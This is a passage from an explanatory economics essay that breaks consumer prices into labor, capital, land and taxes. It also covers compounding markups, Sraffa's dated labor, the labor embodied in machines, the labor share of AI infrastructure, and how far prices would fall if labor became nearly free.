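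General merchandise stores, for example, paid for less labor directly, which took 0.11 percentage points off labor's share of national income between 1997 and 2016, but the labor in their purchases added back 0.08 points.

Outsourcing can still reduce labor's total share if the contractor charges a markup. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of a price, and the firm hands a fifth of their work to a contractor who charges 10 percent more than the wages it pays. If the firm spends as much on that work as before, workers now receive

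0.60 × (0.80 + 0.20/1.10) = 0.589

or 58.9 percent of the price. The remaining 1.1 percent goes to the contractor's owners. Giannoni and Mertens estimate that this effect has been fairly small for the country as a whole.

AI will make direct labor shares harder to interpret. A firm's direct labor share falls whether it replaces its accountants with a software subscription or with outside accountants. To find out whether any work has disappeared, we have to look at the total labor share.

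### Rich and poor households

Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, combined total labor shares for 373 goods and services with a survey of purchases by about 92,000 American households between 1980 and 2015. For each household, he averaged the labor shares of its purchases, weighted by how much it spent on each.

Richer households bought more labor per dollar. The labor share of the basket was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household at the 90th percentile of income than for one at the 10th, and the gap appeared in every decade of the data. Hubmer's published 2023 version reports the same pattern.

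Small differences in budgets can produce a gap this large. By Giannoni and Mertens's shares, a household that moves 10 cents of each dollar from housing to restaurant meals buys 5.4 cents more labor per dollar. Poor households usually spend a larger part of their budgets on housing and electricity, which contain little labor, while rich households spend more on services such as hotels and college.

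Hubmer's calculation treats imports as if Americans had made them. This could distort the comparison between income groups if their import shares differed greatly, but he finds that they are similar. He also uses a single rule for the whole economy to divide self-employed people's earnings between labor and capital, according to the supplement to his 2023 paper. The rule is crude, but it avoids the problem in the grocery dollar, where a farmer's earnings from his own work counted as property income.

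The survey sample also covers only households headed by someone aged 25 to 65, so it leaves out most retired people. The labor shares are averages for each product, so the true gap is larger than Hubmer's estimate if rich people buy handmade furniture and poor people buy flat-pack, but it could be smaller if the rich pay extra mainly for famous brands.

Hubmer concludes that economic growth raises demand for labor-intensive goods and services, because people buy relatively more of them as they get richer. This pattern also means that richer households would gain more from cheaper labor. If prices no longer included any wages and nothing else changed, the richer household would save 6 to 8 cents more per dollar of spending than the poorer one. The poorer household spends more of its money on things like housing, where wages are a small part of the price.

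## What is in the part that does not go to labor?

The 41.2 cents of each consumer dollar that Samuels and Senel count as capital income cover five things: wear on machines and buildings, the return that investors require, rent on land and natural resources, pure profit, and taxes. Their data include taxes in capital income, have no separate category for pure profit, and group land with buildings and most equipment as "other capital". Samuels and Senel list splitting up this category as a next step, which is hard because a company that owns both a factory and the land under it earns a single income from the two.

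### What official statistics record

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (the total of all incomes from production), according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The other half is not all capital income, because it includes the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly pay for their own work. The notes to BEA's *Relation of NIPA GDP to BLS Private Sector Current Dollar Output* (2026) explain that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore counts some of these earnings as labor income.

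Taxes are the easiest part to measure, because governments know what they collect. Taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs, were 6.7 percent of gross domestic income in 2024, according to BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). This figure leaves out taxes on company profits, because companies pay them out of income already counted as profit. The newest version of the data that Samuels and Senel use excludes taxes on products from value added, so a future update of their study should show a smaller capital share.

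Depreciation has to be estimated because no transaction records it. Statisticians add up past purchases of each kind of asset and assume that a certain fraction of the value disappears every year. Private depreciation came to $4.2 trillion in 2025, according to BEA's *Relation of Gross Domestic Product, Gross National Product, Net National Product* (2026). That is 13.7 percent of GDP, calculated from DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product by Major Type of Product* (2026).

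Only a small part of investors' return is visible as a separate payment. Net interest and miscellaneous payments were $611 billion in 2025, according to BEA's *Gross domestic income* (2026), or about 2 percent of GDP. Shareholders get their return from profits, and corporate earnings were much larger than these payments, at 13.37 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that earnings grew 23 percent in a year while GDP grew 6 percent, which implies a share of about 11.5 percent a year earlier.

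Accountants call these earnings profit, but their definition is broader than pure profit. Suppose a baker has $1 million of her own money in ovens and could earn 5 percent a year by investing it elsewhere. The first $50,000 of her annual profit only compensates her for leaving the money in the bakery. If she earned less, she would eventually stop replacing the ovens. Her pure profit is anything above $50,000.

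### Separating the required return from pure profit

To estimate pure profit for a whole economy, we need to know what return investors require, and no survey records it. Herrendorf and Bridgman (2022), in *Labor Share, Markups, and Input-Output Linkages*, infer it from the stock market. Between 2001 and 2016, American shares cost about 55 times their annual dividends, so investors accepted annual dividends of 1.8 percent of the share price. They could also expect dividends to grow with the economy, by about 1.7 percent a year. Adding the two gives a required return of 3.5 percent. Between 1957 and 1973, shares cost only 28 times their dividends, and the same calculation gives 6.1 percent.

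The cost of using capital for a year is then

cost of capital = value of the capital × (required return + depreciation rate)

where the depreciation rate also allows for changes in the price of new equipment. In 2001–2016, the capital stock of US private business outside real estate was worth 1.515 times a year's income. A required return of 3.5 percent on that stock takes about 5 percent of income, and a depreciation rate of 8.8 percent takes another 13 percent. Labor took 69 percent. The remaining 12 percent is pure profit.

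The table repeats this calculation with Herrendorf and Bridgman's estimates for three periods. The figures are percentages of income in the private sector, excluding real estate, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Labor | Depreciation | Required return | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1973 | 74 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 1984–2000 | 71 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| 2001–2016 | 69 | 13 | 5 | 12 |

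The last two columns depend heavily on the required return. Each percentage point added to it moves about 1.5 percent of income from pure profit to the cost of capital. Samuels and Senel assume no pure profit, which for 2001–2016 would mean that investors required about 11.5 percent a year instead of 3.5. That seems too high for a period when they were buying shares at 55 times dividends.

But 3.5 percent may be too low. Herrendorf and Bridgman point out that their stock market data cover only listed companies, which may raise money more cheaply than others. Companies have also kept more of their earnings instead of paying them out, which makes shares look more expensive relative to dividends. Both problems would make the estimate of pure profit too high. On the other hand, pure profit rises to about 13 percent of income when Herrendorf and Bridgman use the interest rate on the safest corporate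 bonds instead of the stock market estimate.

### Land and housing

Herrendorf and Bridgman leave out real estate partly because the official US capital stock does not include land. The data do include the income from land, so rent looks like pure profit. When they add real estate back, pure profit in 2001–2016 rises from 12 to 16 percent of income.

Other statistics do include land but value it roughly. BLS divides capital into 90 types of asset and estimates what a year's use of each is worth. For land outside farming, it relies on the book values that companies report to the tax authorities. A book value is usually what the owner paid, so a department store that bought its city block in 1950 may report a value far below what the land is worth now.

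*Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sectoral Level* (Valentinyi and Herrendorf, 2008) uses input-output tables to divide US income among labor, land, structures and equipment. The table shows its estimates for three broad sectors, in percent, with structures and equipment combined.

| | Labor | Land | Structures and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 46 | 18 | 36 |
| Manufacturing | 67 | 3 | 30 |
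| Services | 66 | 6 | 28 |

Land explains most of the difference between agriculture's capital share and that of other sectors. Services use more land relative to their income than manufacturing does, probably because shops, offices and homes stand where land is expensive. Since services make up most of the economy, these estimates imply that about 5 percent of all income goes to land. The estimates are for the US economy in 1997, so land's share may have changed since.

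When a farmer rents a field, BEA counts the landlord's income as value added in real estate, not in agriculture. Looking only at agriculture therefore misses this rent. Tracing the whole supply chain of wheat includes it, because the rent is one of the farm's purchases.

Housing matters most for consumers. The national accounts treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves, and BEA estimates that rent from what tenants pay for similar homes. Housing made up 10.7 percent of US final demand in 2016. Consumer spending is about 68 percent of GDP, according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025), so roughly 16 cents of each dollar households spend goes to housing, and about 13 of those cents go to something other than labor.

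To estimate how much of this is rent on land, we need to separate the value of the land from the value of the building. Davis and Palumbo (2008) estimated that land accounted for 36 percent of home values in large American cities between 1984 and 1998. At that ratio, a $500,000 home is a $320,000 building on $180,000 of land. Suppose owners require a 5 percent return and the building loses 1.5 percent of its value each year. They then need $20,800 a year in rent for the building and $9,000 for the land, so the land's share is 30 percent. If they expect the land to gain 2 percent a year in value, they need only $5,400 for it, and its share falls to 21 percent. On these assumptions, about 3 or 4 cents of each dollar that households spend goes to rent on the land under homes, including some property tax.

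Calculations like this one assume that the price of land reflects the rent it will earn. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) shows why it may not. In its model, young people save for old age by buying land, so the price of land rises with their wages. If labor productivity grows faster than land productivity, and businesses can fairly easily replace land with other inputs, rents grow more slowly than wages. Land then costs more than all its future rents are worth, and buyers pay the extra because they expect to resell it. Multiplying land values by a normal rate of return would overstate rent in such an economy. The problem also appears in data from Korea, where the OECD paper *Has the labour share declined* suggests that rising land values were a key reason capital's share rose during land price bubbles.

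The rent on homes has also grown over time. Rognlie (2016) studied the share of income that owners of capital receive after depreciation in large developed economies. He concluded that building homes had become more expensive and land scarcer. People therefore had less housing than they otherwise would have, but rent per unit rose by more than enough to offset this, so owners' share of income increased. The supply of land doesn't respond much to high prices. During the American housing boom of the early 2000s, the amount of residential land grew more slowly than it had in the late 1990s.

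If the national averages apply to the domestic part of consumer spending, the 41.2 cents split very roughly into 6 cents for taxes, 12 for depreciation and 4 or 5 for land, which leaves around 18 for the required return and pure profit together. The true remainder is probably somewhat smaller, since sales taxes and housing both make up a larger share of consumer spending than of the rest of the economy.

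### Why energy is not a separate category

Energy isn't on the list, even though every product needs it, because energy is itself a product, like flour, and its price divides into the same kinds of income. The money paid for a barrel of oil goes to the crew on the rig, the owners of the rig, the government, and whoever owns the deposit.

BLS lists energy as an input when it studies individual industries, along with the materials and services they buy. For private business as a whole, BLS (2025) explains growth only by capital, labor and productivity. At that level, energy that one business sells to another is not counted separately, like the flour in the loaf of bread.

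It is still useful to know how much of a price pays for energy, but there are several ways to count it. In the three-industry economy described earlier, food producers spend 10 cents of each dollar of sales on energy, but this leaves out the energy their suppliers use. Energy sales along the whole supply chain add up to 15.6 cents, but this includes energy that energy firms sell to each other and the cost of services they buy. The energy industry's value added, 12.5 cents per dollar of food, avoids both problems. It consists of 3.1 cents of labor, 4.7 of capital income and 4.7 of rent.

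Food's total labor share of 53.1 percent already includes those 3.1 cents of labor, so the 12.5 cents should appear as an "of which" item. Adding them to the shares of labor, capital and rent would bring the total to 112.5 percent of the price.

For real products, energy's share is usually small. It was 3.7 cents of the American grocery dollar in 2023, and only 0.9 cents of that was wages. In BEA's industry accounts, mining (which includes oil and gas extraction) and utilities each produced less than 2 percent of US GDP in 2023.

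The rent inside energy prices varies a lot from year to year. Economists usually estimate it as what an oil company has left after paying all its costs, including a normal return on its wells and equipment. If a barrel costs $40 to produce and its price rises from $60 to $80, the rent doubles from $20 to $40. Samuels and Senel's category of other capital also includes this rent. Oil and gas extraction is one of the five industries where that category's share most exceeds its share in the supply chain.

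Energy can be a small share of cost and still be hard for an economy to do without. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Estimating factor shares from historical, country-year level data from 1965–2019*, treat power as a separate input and estimate how GDP per worker grows when countries use more power per worker. Cost shares only show who gets paid now, so this approach is a better starting point for asking whether energy would limit growth in an automated economy.

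### How markups compound

Pure profit at one stage of a supply chain becomes part of the next stage's costs. Suppose a farm, a mill and a bakery each pay $1.00 in wages per loaf of bread, need no capital or land, and charge 10 percent more than their costs.

| | Bought from supplier | Wages | Total cost | Markup | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| Mill | $1.10 | $1.00 | $2.10 | $0.21 | $2.31 |
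| Bakery | $2.31 | $1.00 | $3.31 | $0.33 | $3.64 |

The loaf contains $3.00 of wages and sells for $3.64, so the total markup is 21 percent even though no firm marks up its costs by more than 10 percent. All three firms mark up the farmworkers' dollar, so it accounts for $1.33 of the final price. Economists call this compounding double marginalization. Workers receive 82 percent of what the shopper pays. They would receive 91 percent if a single company did all the work and added a 10 percent markup.

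Markups accumulate as firms buy inputs from each other, and Herrendorf and Bridgman find that this roughly doubles markups in the United States. In 2001–2016, goods producers charged an average of 7.8 percent above cost and service firms 6.6 percent, but the markup for the two sectors together was 13.7 percent. If we ignored the inputs that firms buy from each other, we would put the goods producers' markup at 22 percent, because we would count their suppliers' markups as theirs. The estimate assumes that firms buy most of their inputs from other companies, since a company doesn't charge itself a markup. They cite evidence that goods producers do.

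A powerful customer can raise the price consumers pay even as it forces its suppliers to charge less. *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (Bizzarri, 2025) shows this in a theoretical model where every firm can influence the prices of both what it buys and what it sells. A large buyer pushes down its supplier's price by buying less, so it also makes less, and the price of its own product rises. Models that give market power only to sellers therefore underestimate the final price. However, the buyer's power need not reduce output if the buyer and seller can agree on the quantity that is best for them jointly and then bargain over how to divide the gains.

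### Did rising markups reduce labor's share?

Labor's share of income in the US private sector, excluding real estate, fell from 74.1 percent in 1957–1973 to 69.2 percent in 2001–2016. Herrendorf and Bridgman attribute most of this decline to markups. The average markup rose from 4.0 to 7.8 percent in the goods sector and from 3.3 to 6.6 percent in services. With compounding, the total markup rose from 7.2 to 13.7 percent. If markups had not risen, labor's share would have fallen only to 73.5 percent.

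They find a smaller role for automation. It probably explains why labor's share of the combined cost of labor and capital fell from 81 to 70 percent in the goods sector. But the goods sector shrank from 46 to 19 percent of final output, and labor's share rose slightly in services. The shift in spending toward services nearly canceled automation's effect on labor's share in the economy as a whole. That shift would not offset the effect of AI that automated services in the same way.

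Housing also explains little of the decline. Labor's share fell by 6.2 percentage points with real estate included and by 4.9 without it, so real estate accounts for about a fifth of the decline. This doesn't contradict Rognlie, who looked at income after depreciation and at several countries.

A change in bookkeeping could explain more. BEA began to count software as investment in 1999, and R&D and entertainment originals in 2013, and it revised the older data to match. Before 2013, a company's spending on research was treated as a running cost. Counting it as investment adds to measured income, and the addition goes to owners. When Herrendorf and Bridgman undo these revisions, labor's share falls by only about one percentage point, from 74.3 to 73.2 percent. Markups still rise, from 9.7 to 14.6 percent, but labor's share of costs also rises and almost offsets their effect.

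Economists also disagree about how large markups are. Herrendorf and Bridgman note that industry studies commonly use about 25 percent, and that studies of listed companies find similar or higher markups. Most of the gap between these markups and pure profit comes from fixed costs. Suppose a publisher spends $80,000 on writing and editing a textbook, then prints 2,000 copies at $10 each and sells them for $52. The price is more than five times the cost of printing one more copy. But total costs are $100,000 and sales are $104,000, so pure profit is 4 percent of costs.

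Studies of individual companies typically measure the first kind of markup. Herrendorf and Bridgman assume that twice the output always takes twice the inputs, which rules out fixed costs, so their markup measures pure profit. Their approach is better for dividing a price into incomes, because the $80,000 includes the wages of writers and editors. A textbook's markup of the first kind can be several hundred percent even if most of its price is not profit.

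Their estimate of how much markups rose is less certain than their estimate of the recent level. They tried several definitions of the private sector and two ways of estimating the required return. For 2001–2016, all the versions that excluded real estate gave markups of about 13 to 15 percent. For 1957–1973, using labor's share in corporations instead of in the whole private sector cut the estimate from about 7 percent to 3.7 percent, which would make the rise considerably larger.

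## How much labor is in the machines that replace workers?

When a bakery replaces some of its bakers with a new oven line, an input-output table shows less labor and more capital income. But people built the line, and as with the farm's tractor, the table does not count their wages as labor.

Economists have two ways of counting the wages paid to make machines. The older method, by the Italian economist Piero Sraffa, traces labor back through earlier periods of production. The newer one adds purchases of machines to the input-output table.

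### Labor of past dates

Sraffa's method replaces a product's inputs with the labor and inputs that would make them a year earlier. It then does the same to those earlier inputs, and so on. He called this a reduction to dated quantities of labor. As *Notes on Sraffa's Production, Chapter 6* (2013) sets it out, the result is an endless series:

price = L₀w + L₁w(1 + r) + L₂w(1 + r)² + …

L₀ is the labor done in the year of sale, L₁ is the labor done a year earlier, w is the wage, and r is investors' yearly return. Labor done two years before the sale is counted with two years of interest because whoever paid those wages waited two years for the money.

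Suppose a product sells for $1.00. Workers get 50 cents, a landowner gets 6 cents, and the owner of the machines gets 44 cents. The machines cost 40 cents a year ago and wore out making the product, so the other 4 cents are a 10 percent return. Suppose the companies that made the machines split their revenue in the same proportions, and so did the companies that made *their* machines. The table shows where the dollar goes, in cents.

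| Years before the sale | Wages | Rent | Interest | Paid for earlier machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| **All years** | **83.3** | **10.0** | **6.7** | **0** |

The last column shrinks toward zero, so eventually none of the price is attributed to machines. Labor's share comes to 83.3 percent, compared with 50 percent in the final producer's accounts. The rest is interest and rent, which grow with every round. Tracing further back doesn't turn them into labor, because interest pays for waiting and rent pays for land, and earlier workers produced neither.

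In *Removing an 'insuperable obstacle' in the way of an objectivist analysis*, Kurz and Salvadori (2005) traced Sraffa's thinking through his unpublished notes. He at first assumed that durable equipment needed to earn no interest, but gave this up in 1928 because owners would move their money to industries that paid better.

How much interest remains depends on how long the money is tied up. If five years passed between paying for the machines and selling the product, and the final producer still paid 44 cents for capital, interest would account for 23 cents of the dollar and wages for only 69.

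Two products can contain the same amount of labor and have different prices. In one of Sraffa's examples, a product like aged wine takes 20 units of labor eight years before the sale. A product like an oak chest takes 19 units in the year of the sale and 1 unit 25 years earlier, when somebody planted the tree. With no interest, they cost the same. At positive rates below about 17 percent, the wine costs more. Above that, the chest costs more, because 25 years of compound interest add so much to the cost of planting the tree.

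The series uses today's production methods at every step, as the Leontief inverse does, and describes the labor needed to *reproduce* the inputs. *Notes on Sraffa's Production, Chapter 6* objects that a series this long would eventually reach a time before there were any people, but that would be a problem only if the series described history.

### Machines that last for years

The example above assumed that machines wear out in a year. Most last longer, which makes it harder to say how much of the builders' labor belongs to each year's output. Accountants spread the cost evenly. If a machine costs C and lasts n years, the formula that Kurz and Salvadori found in Sraffa's notes gives

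annual charge = C × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A $10,000 oven that lasts ten years has an annual charge of $1,295 at 5 percent interest. In the first year, $500 of this is interest and $795 repays part of the oven's original cost. In the tenth year, $62 is interest and $1,233 is repayment. So a loaf from an old oven seems to contain more of the oven builders' labor than an identical loaf from a new one, and both amounts change with the interest rate.

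Sraffa wanted amounts of labor that did not depend on the interest rate, so he eventually dropped this approach. He instead treated a bakery as making two products each year, bread and an oven that is one year older. This gives consistent prices, but it can put negative amounts of labor into the series, because replacing a year-old oven with what produced it means taking a new oven plus a year's labor and flour, then subtracting the year's bread.

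The labor in machines is simpler to count for an industry as a whole. In one of his early notes, Sraffa imagines 100 looms that last ten years each, with ages spread evenly. Every year the weavers scrap ten looms and buy ten new ones. These purchases are as regular as purchases of yarn, so we can count the labor in ten new looms as part of the labor in the year's cloth.

It works less well when an industry is growing or its technology is changing. A warehouse company that bought its first thousand robots this year has used up only a small part of them. We should count only that wear, which requires estimating how long the robots will last.

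### Adding machines to the tables

A capital-flow table records which industries buy which capital goods. *Endogenizing Capital in the Value Added Analysis of Trade* builds such tables for several countries and assigns the value added in capital goods to the industries that use them. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* does something similar for the United States. It adds each industry's equipment and the wear on that equipment to find how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself.

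The algebra barely changes. Let D be a grid like A, except that each entry is the amount of a capital good that an industry wears out per dollar of output. The total labor shares are then

λ = (I − A′ − D′)⁻¹l

We can try this by adding a fourth industry, which makes machines, to the invented three-industry economy. For each dollar of sales, the machine makers spend 5 cents on energy, 20 on services, 55 on labor, 15 on capital and 5 on rent. Suppose two thirds of what every industry pays for capital goes to replacing worn-out machines, and the rest is the owners' return. The table shows, in cents, how this changes the division of a dollar spent on food. The last column is off by a tenth of a cent because of rounding.

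| | Machines counted as capital income | Machines traced to their makers |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 53.1 | 68.6 |
| Capital | 28.1 | 10.9 |
| Rent | 18.8 | 20.6 |

The change in accounting alone raises labor's share by more than 15 percentage points. Rent rises a little because machine makers and their suppliers also need land. Only the owners' return remains in the capital row.

For American consumer spending, the correction is probably smaller. About 12 cents of each dollar cover depreciation. Investment goods are about 63 percent labor, including an estimate for foreign workers, so counting the labor used to make the machines and buildings adds about 8 cents of wages. That would raise the total labor share from 54 to about 62 percent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the assets wearing out contain as much labor as the average investment good.

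### When no part of the supply chain needs people

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two economists who study advanced AI, Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind. When Imas said that some things had been completely automated, Trammell replied that in one sense nothing has been. Machines may do the whole final step, but people still work further up the supply chain, including on the machines.

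Trammell gave American computers and electronics as an example. He said that owners at all stages of production receive around 50 percent of the price, and that this network-adjusted capital share had been very stable. This fits Giannoni and Mertens's estimate that labor received 54.9 percent in 2016. Their method does not trace machines back to their makers. If Trammell's method doesn't either, the true capital share is lower than he said.

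Capital's direct share of the computer and electronic products industry's production rose from 14.3 percent in 1987 to 30.3 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025). This increase is not necessarily due to automation. The percentages are shares of everything the industry produces, including the value of the parts it buys, so if companies spend less of their revenue on parts, the shares of their own workers and their own capital can both rise.

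Trammell expects the capital share of at least some goods to reach 100 percent eventually, which he calls a "qualitative shift". Reaching 100 percent requires machines that can do every job in the supply chain and buyers who don't care whether a person was involved.

If making robots takes any human labor, that labor limits how many robots there can be. Suppose each robot takes 100 hours of human work somewhere in its supply chain, such as inspecting a mine or repairing a chip factory. If 100 million people each spent 2,000 hours a year on this work, they could supply enough labor for 2 billion robots a year. If a tenth of all robots wore out every year, the total could never exceed 20 billion, however good the robots were. Cutting the human work to 10 hours per robot would raise the limit to 200 billion. Cutting it to zero would remove the labor limit, though energy, minerals or something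 else could still limit the total.

Trammell's essay for the research organization Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), gives a simple equation for that case:

growth in the number of machines = sAK − δK

The equation has no term for labor. K is the number of machines, s the fraction of them that build other machines, A the number each of those can build in a year, and δ the fraction of all machines that wear out each year. If 60 percent of machines build other machines, each of these finishes one every two years, and a tenth of all machines wear out annually, the number of machines grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in less than four years.

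In practice the change might not feel abrupt. An economy that needed 10 hours of human work per robot could grow enormously before it reached the limit, so the years before full automation could look a lot like the years after it. Even if some goods were fully automated, labor's share of all income could stay high, because people might buy all they want of what machines make and spend the rest of their money on concerts and other things they want humans to do. Forethought's essay argues that this probably won't keep labor's share high in the long run, partly because machines will keep producing new things to buy.

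### The labor in AI's own supply chain

The supply chain behind AI itself matters most, because economic growth could speed up dramatically if AI systems and robots produced most of the economy's value and took very little labor to make. If either condition failed, a shortage of workers would still hold growth back. Coal eased a similar limit on land during the Industrial Revolution. A mine takes up far less land than the forest needed to supply the same heat, so industry could grow without using much more land.

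Many people track how fast AI is growing. Its total labor share might be just as important, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no published estimate of it. In the closest work, Carey (2026) of Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables for a different purpose, to see how a supply shock would spread, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such a shock as the United States.

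Some of the data needed to answer this question is available. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* reports an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that about 56 percent of spending on AI infrastructure goes to chips, 12 percent to networking and server racks, 18 percent to power and cooling, and 15 percent to construction.

Chip design is hard to measure because Nvidia, the leading designer, has other companies make its chips abroad. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues (2026) find that official statistics miss most of the value that American designers create this way. They estimate that this has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If the income is missing from the accounts, we can't use an input-output table to work out how much of it goes to engineers and how much to shareholders.

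For fabrication, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Capital Share for Manufacturing* (2025) puts capital at 17.4 percent of the cost of making semiconductors and other electronic components in the United States in 2022. This share leaves out the capital used to produce purchased materials and services, which are counted as separate costs, and the category includes many components simpler than the chips made in the industry's expensive factories. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from Taiwan, where the proportions could be quite different.

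Chipmaking equipment is probably the largest gap. Tracing the labor in the machines that print circuits onto silicon would require a capital-flow table that covers at least Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and lists chipmaking equipment separately from other machinery.

Construction still needs people. A single data center of 250,000 square feet can take about 1,500 skilled tradespeople to build, according to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* that the country will need 140,000 electricians, welders, pipefitters and other construction workers by 2030. To turn these headcounts into a labor share, we would also need to know what the workers earn, how long each project takes and what it costs.

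Once a data center is running, it needs electricity. Labor's total share for electricity, gas and water was 35.8 percent in 2016, not counting the labor of building the power plants.

We can combine these pieces into a very rough estimate of the labor in the infrastructure. The table uses labor shares from broader categories: American electronics for chips and networking, manufactured goods worldwide for power and cooling equipment, and the domestic part of US investment for construction.

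| | Share of spending | Assumed labor share | Labor, in cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 56% | 55% | 31 |
| Networking and racks | 12% | 55% | 7 |
| Power and cooling | 18% | 51% | 9 |
| Construction | 15% | 64% | 10 |

Labor gets about 56 percent of the spending, after adjusting for rounding that makes the shares add up to 101 percent. This estimate assumes that labor's share is the same for AI chips as for other electronics, but Nvidia probably earns much more profit per chip than most electronics companies do. If labor's share of the chips were only 20 percent, its share of the total would be about 36 percent. Neither estimate includes the labor of people who develop AI models or build chipmaking equipment.

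Labor's share of the price could also be low because the seller's profit is high. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to design and make, of which $18 is wages. Labor is 18 percent of the price but 60 percent of the cost. The chip company might look highly automated, but it would need as many engineers as before to double its output. Labor's share of the cost is therefore the better measure for predicting growth.

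Shortages can have the same effect. Patel says that renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, costs more than it did three years ago, although much better chips are now available. The extra rent goes to the chip's owner and pays for no additional work, so labor's share of AI services falls even though no work has been automated.

Labor can also hold back growth even if it is a small part of the cost. A shortage of electricians may delay a data center worth billions of dollars. Contractors will then raise pay to compete for electricians, which PwC says is already happening, and labor's share of the cost will tend to rise. A low labor share is therefore stronger evidence that labor isn't holding back growth if it stays low while the industry is expanding quickly.

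## How far would prices fall if labor became nearly free?

In the invented three-industry economy, free labor would cut the price of food by 53 percent if no other income changed. If machines became cheaper too, the price would fall by 75 percent, or by 60 percent if the yearly payment for each dollar of capital also doubled. Removing wages alone would cut the prices of what American consumers buy by about half.

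### If only wages change

A dollar spent on food in the invented economy pays 53.1 cents to workers, 28.1 cents to owners of capital and 18.8 cents to landowners, counting every stage of the supply chain. If the cost of labor falls by a fraction f and every other payment stays the same,

new price = 1 − 0.531f

A 90 percent fall in the cost of labor therefore lowers the price from $1.00 to 52 cents, a fall of 48 percent. Free labor lowers it to 47 cents, only 5 cents further, so machine labor doesn't need to be free to have most of its effect on the price.

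All the falls in food prices given here are measured against the rent on a fixed amount of land, so a 53 percent fall means that the rent from one acre buys a little more than twice as much food as before. Dollars would be a poor measure because a central bank could respond to cheap labor by creating more money, which might leave bread at $4.00 a loaf and raise landowners' dollar incomes instead.

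### If machines become cheaper too

Keeping the payment for capital at 28.1 cents is unrealistic because people build the machines, so cheaper labor would make machines cheaper too. Suppose that, counting all stages of production, 55 cents of each dollar spent on capital goods goes to labor, 30 cents to capital and 15 cents to rent. These shares are invented, and the labor share is lower than for the capital goods in the earlier example. Suppose also that owners still receive the same yearly payment for each dollar of capital, so a machine that costs half as much earns half as much.

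Let q be the price of capital goods after labor becomes free, as a fraction of the old price. Then

q = 0.30q + 0.15

The makers of machines also use machines, which is why q appears on both sides. The solution is q = 0.15/0.70 = 0.21, so capital goods cost about a fifth of what they did. The price of food becomes

0.281 × 0.21 + 0.188 = 0.25

which is a fall of 75 percent. Rent now makes up about three quarters of the price.

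Prices would take time to fall, because buildings and equipment bought at the old prices would stay in use. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. At 3 percent a year, a building takes about 23 years to lose half its value. Prices could fall sooner if new bakeries with cheap ovens took customers from existing bakeries, whose owners would then lose part of their investment.

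Research on tariffs suggests that their effect on the price of capital goods can matter more than their direct effect. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, reports estimates for a trade war that makes imported machinery more expensive for American firms. US consumption falls by 0.6 percent if capital stays fixed, but can fall by 2.6 percent once firms have time to cut back on machines. Cheap machine labor would push consumption in the opposite direction by making capital goods cheaper.

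Whether food has become cheaper or more expensive now depends on the unit used to measure its price. Food has fallen to 25 percent of its old price and capital goods to 21 percent, so food has become 16 percent more expensive measured in capital goods. Measured in hours of human work, the result depends on what happens to wages.

Rent could also change. With free labor and a constant return on capital, every price in this economy is proportional to rent. If the dollar rent on an acre quadrupled, the dollar price of food would be about the same as it is now.

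Growth doesn't always push rents up. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses data on the Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750 onward. Land should have become much scarcer, but rents stayed close to flat, probably because of the switch to coal described earlier. An automated economy might have similar substitutes for land, but it would also need land for factories, mines and solar panels.

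### If owners demand a higher return

The 75 percent fall assumes that a dollar of capital still costs the same amount to use for a year. If that yearly payment doubles, the makers of capital goods pay 0.60q for their own machines instead of 0.30q. Capital goods then cost 0.15/(1 − 0.60) = 0.375 of the old price, and food costs

2 × 0.281 × 0.375 + 0.188 = 0.40

so it falls by 60 percent instead of 75. The table shows the results for other payments, with free labor throughout and all old prices equal to 1.

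| Yearly payment per dollar of capital | Price of capital goods | Price of food | Change in food price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.21 | 0.25 | −75% |
| 1.5 times | 0.27 | 0.30 | −70% |
| 2 times | 0.38 | 0.40 | −60% |
| 2.5 times | 0.60 | 0.61 | −39% |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 1.45 | +45% |

As the yearly payment for using machines rises, prices rise faster and faster, because machines help make other machines and the higher payment is added to the cost each time. If the payment tripled, food would cost more than it did when people did all the work. At 3.33 times the old payment, machine makers would owe all their revenue for the use of their own machines, and no price could cover their costs.

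The yearly payment covers depreciation and the return that investors require. The earlier estimates for the United States in 2001–2016 were 8.8 percent for depreciation and 3.5 percent for the required return, or 12.3 cents per dollar of capital in total. For the payment to double with no change in depreciation, the required return would have to rise to 15.8 percent.

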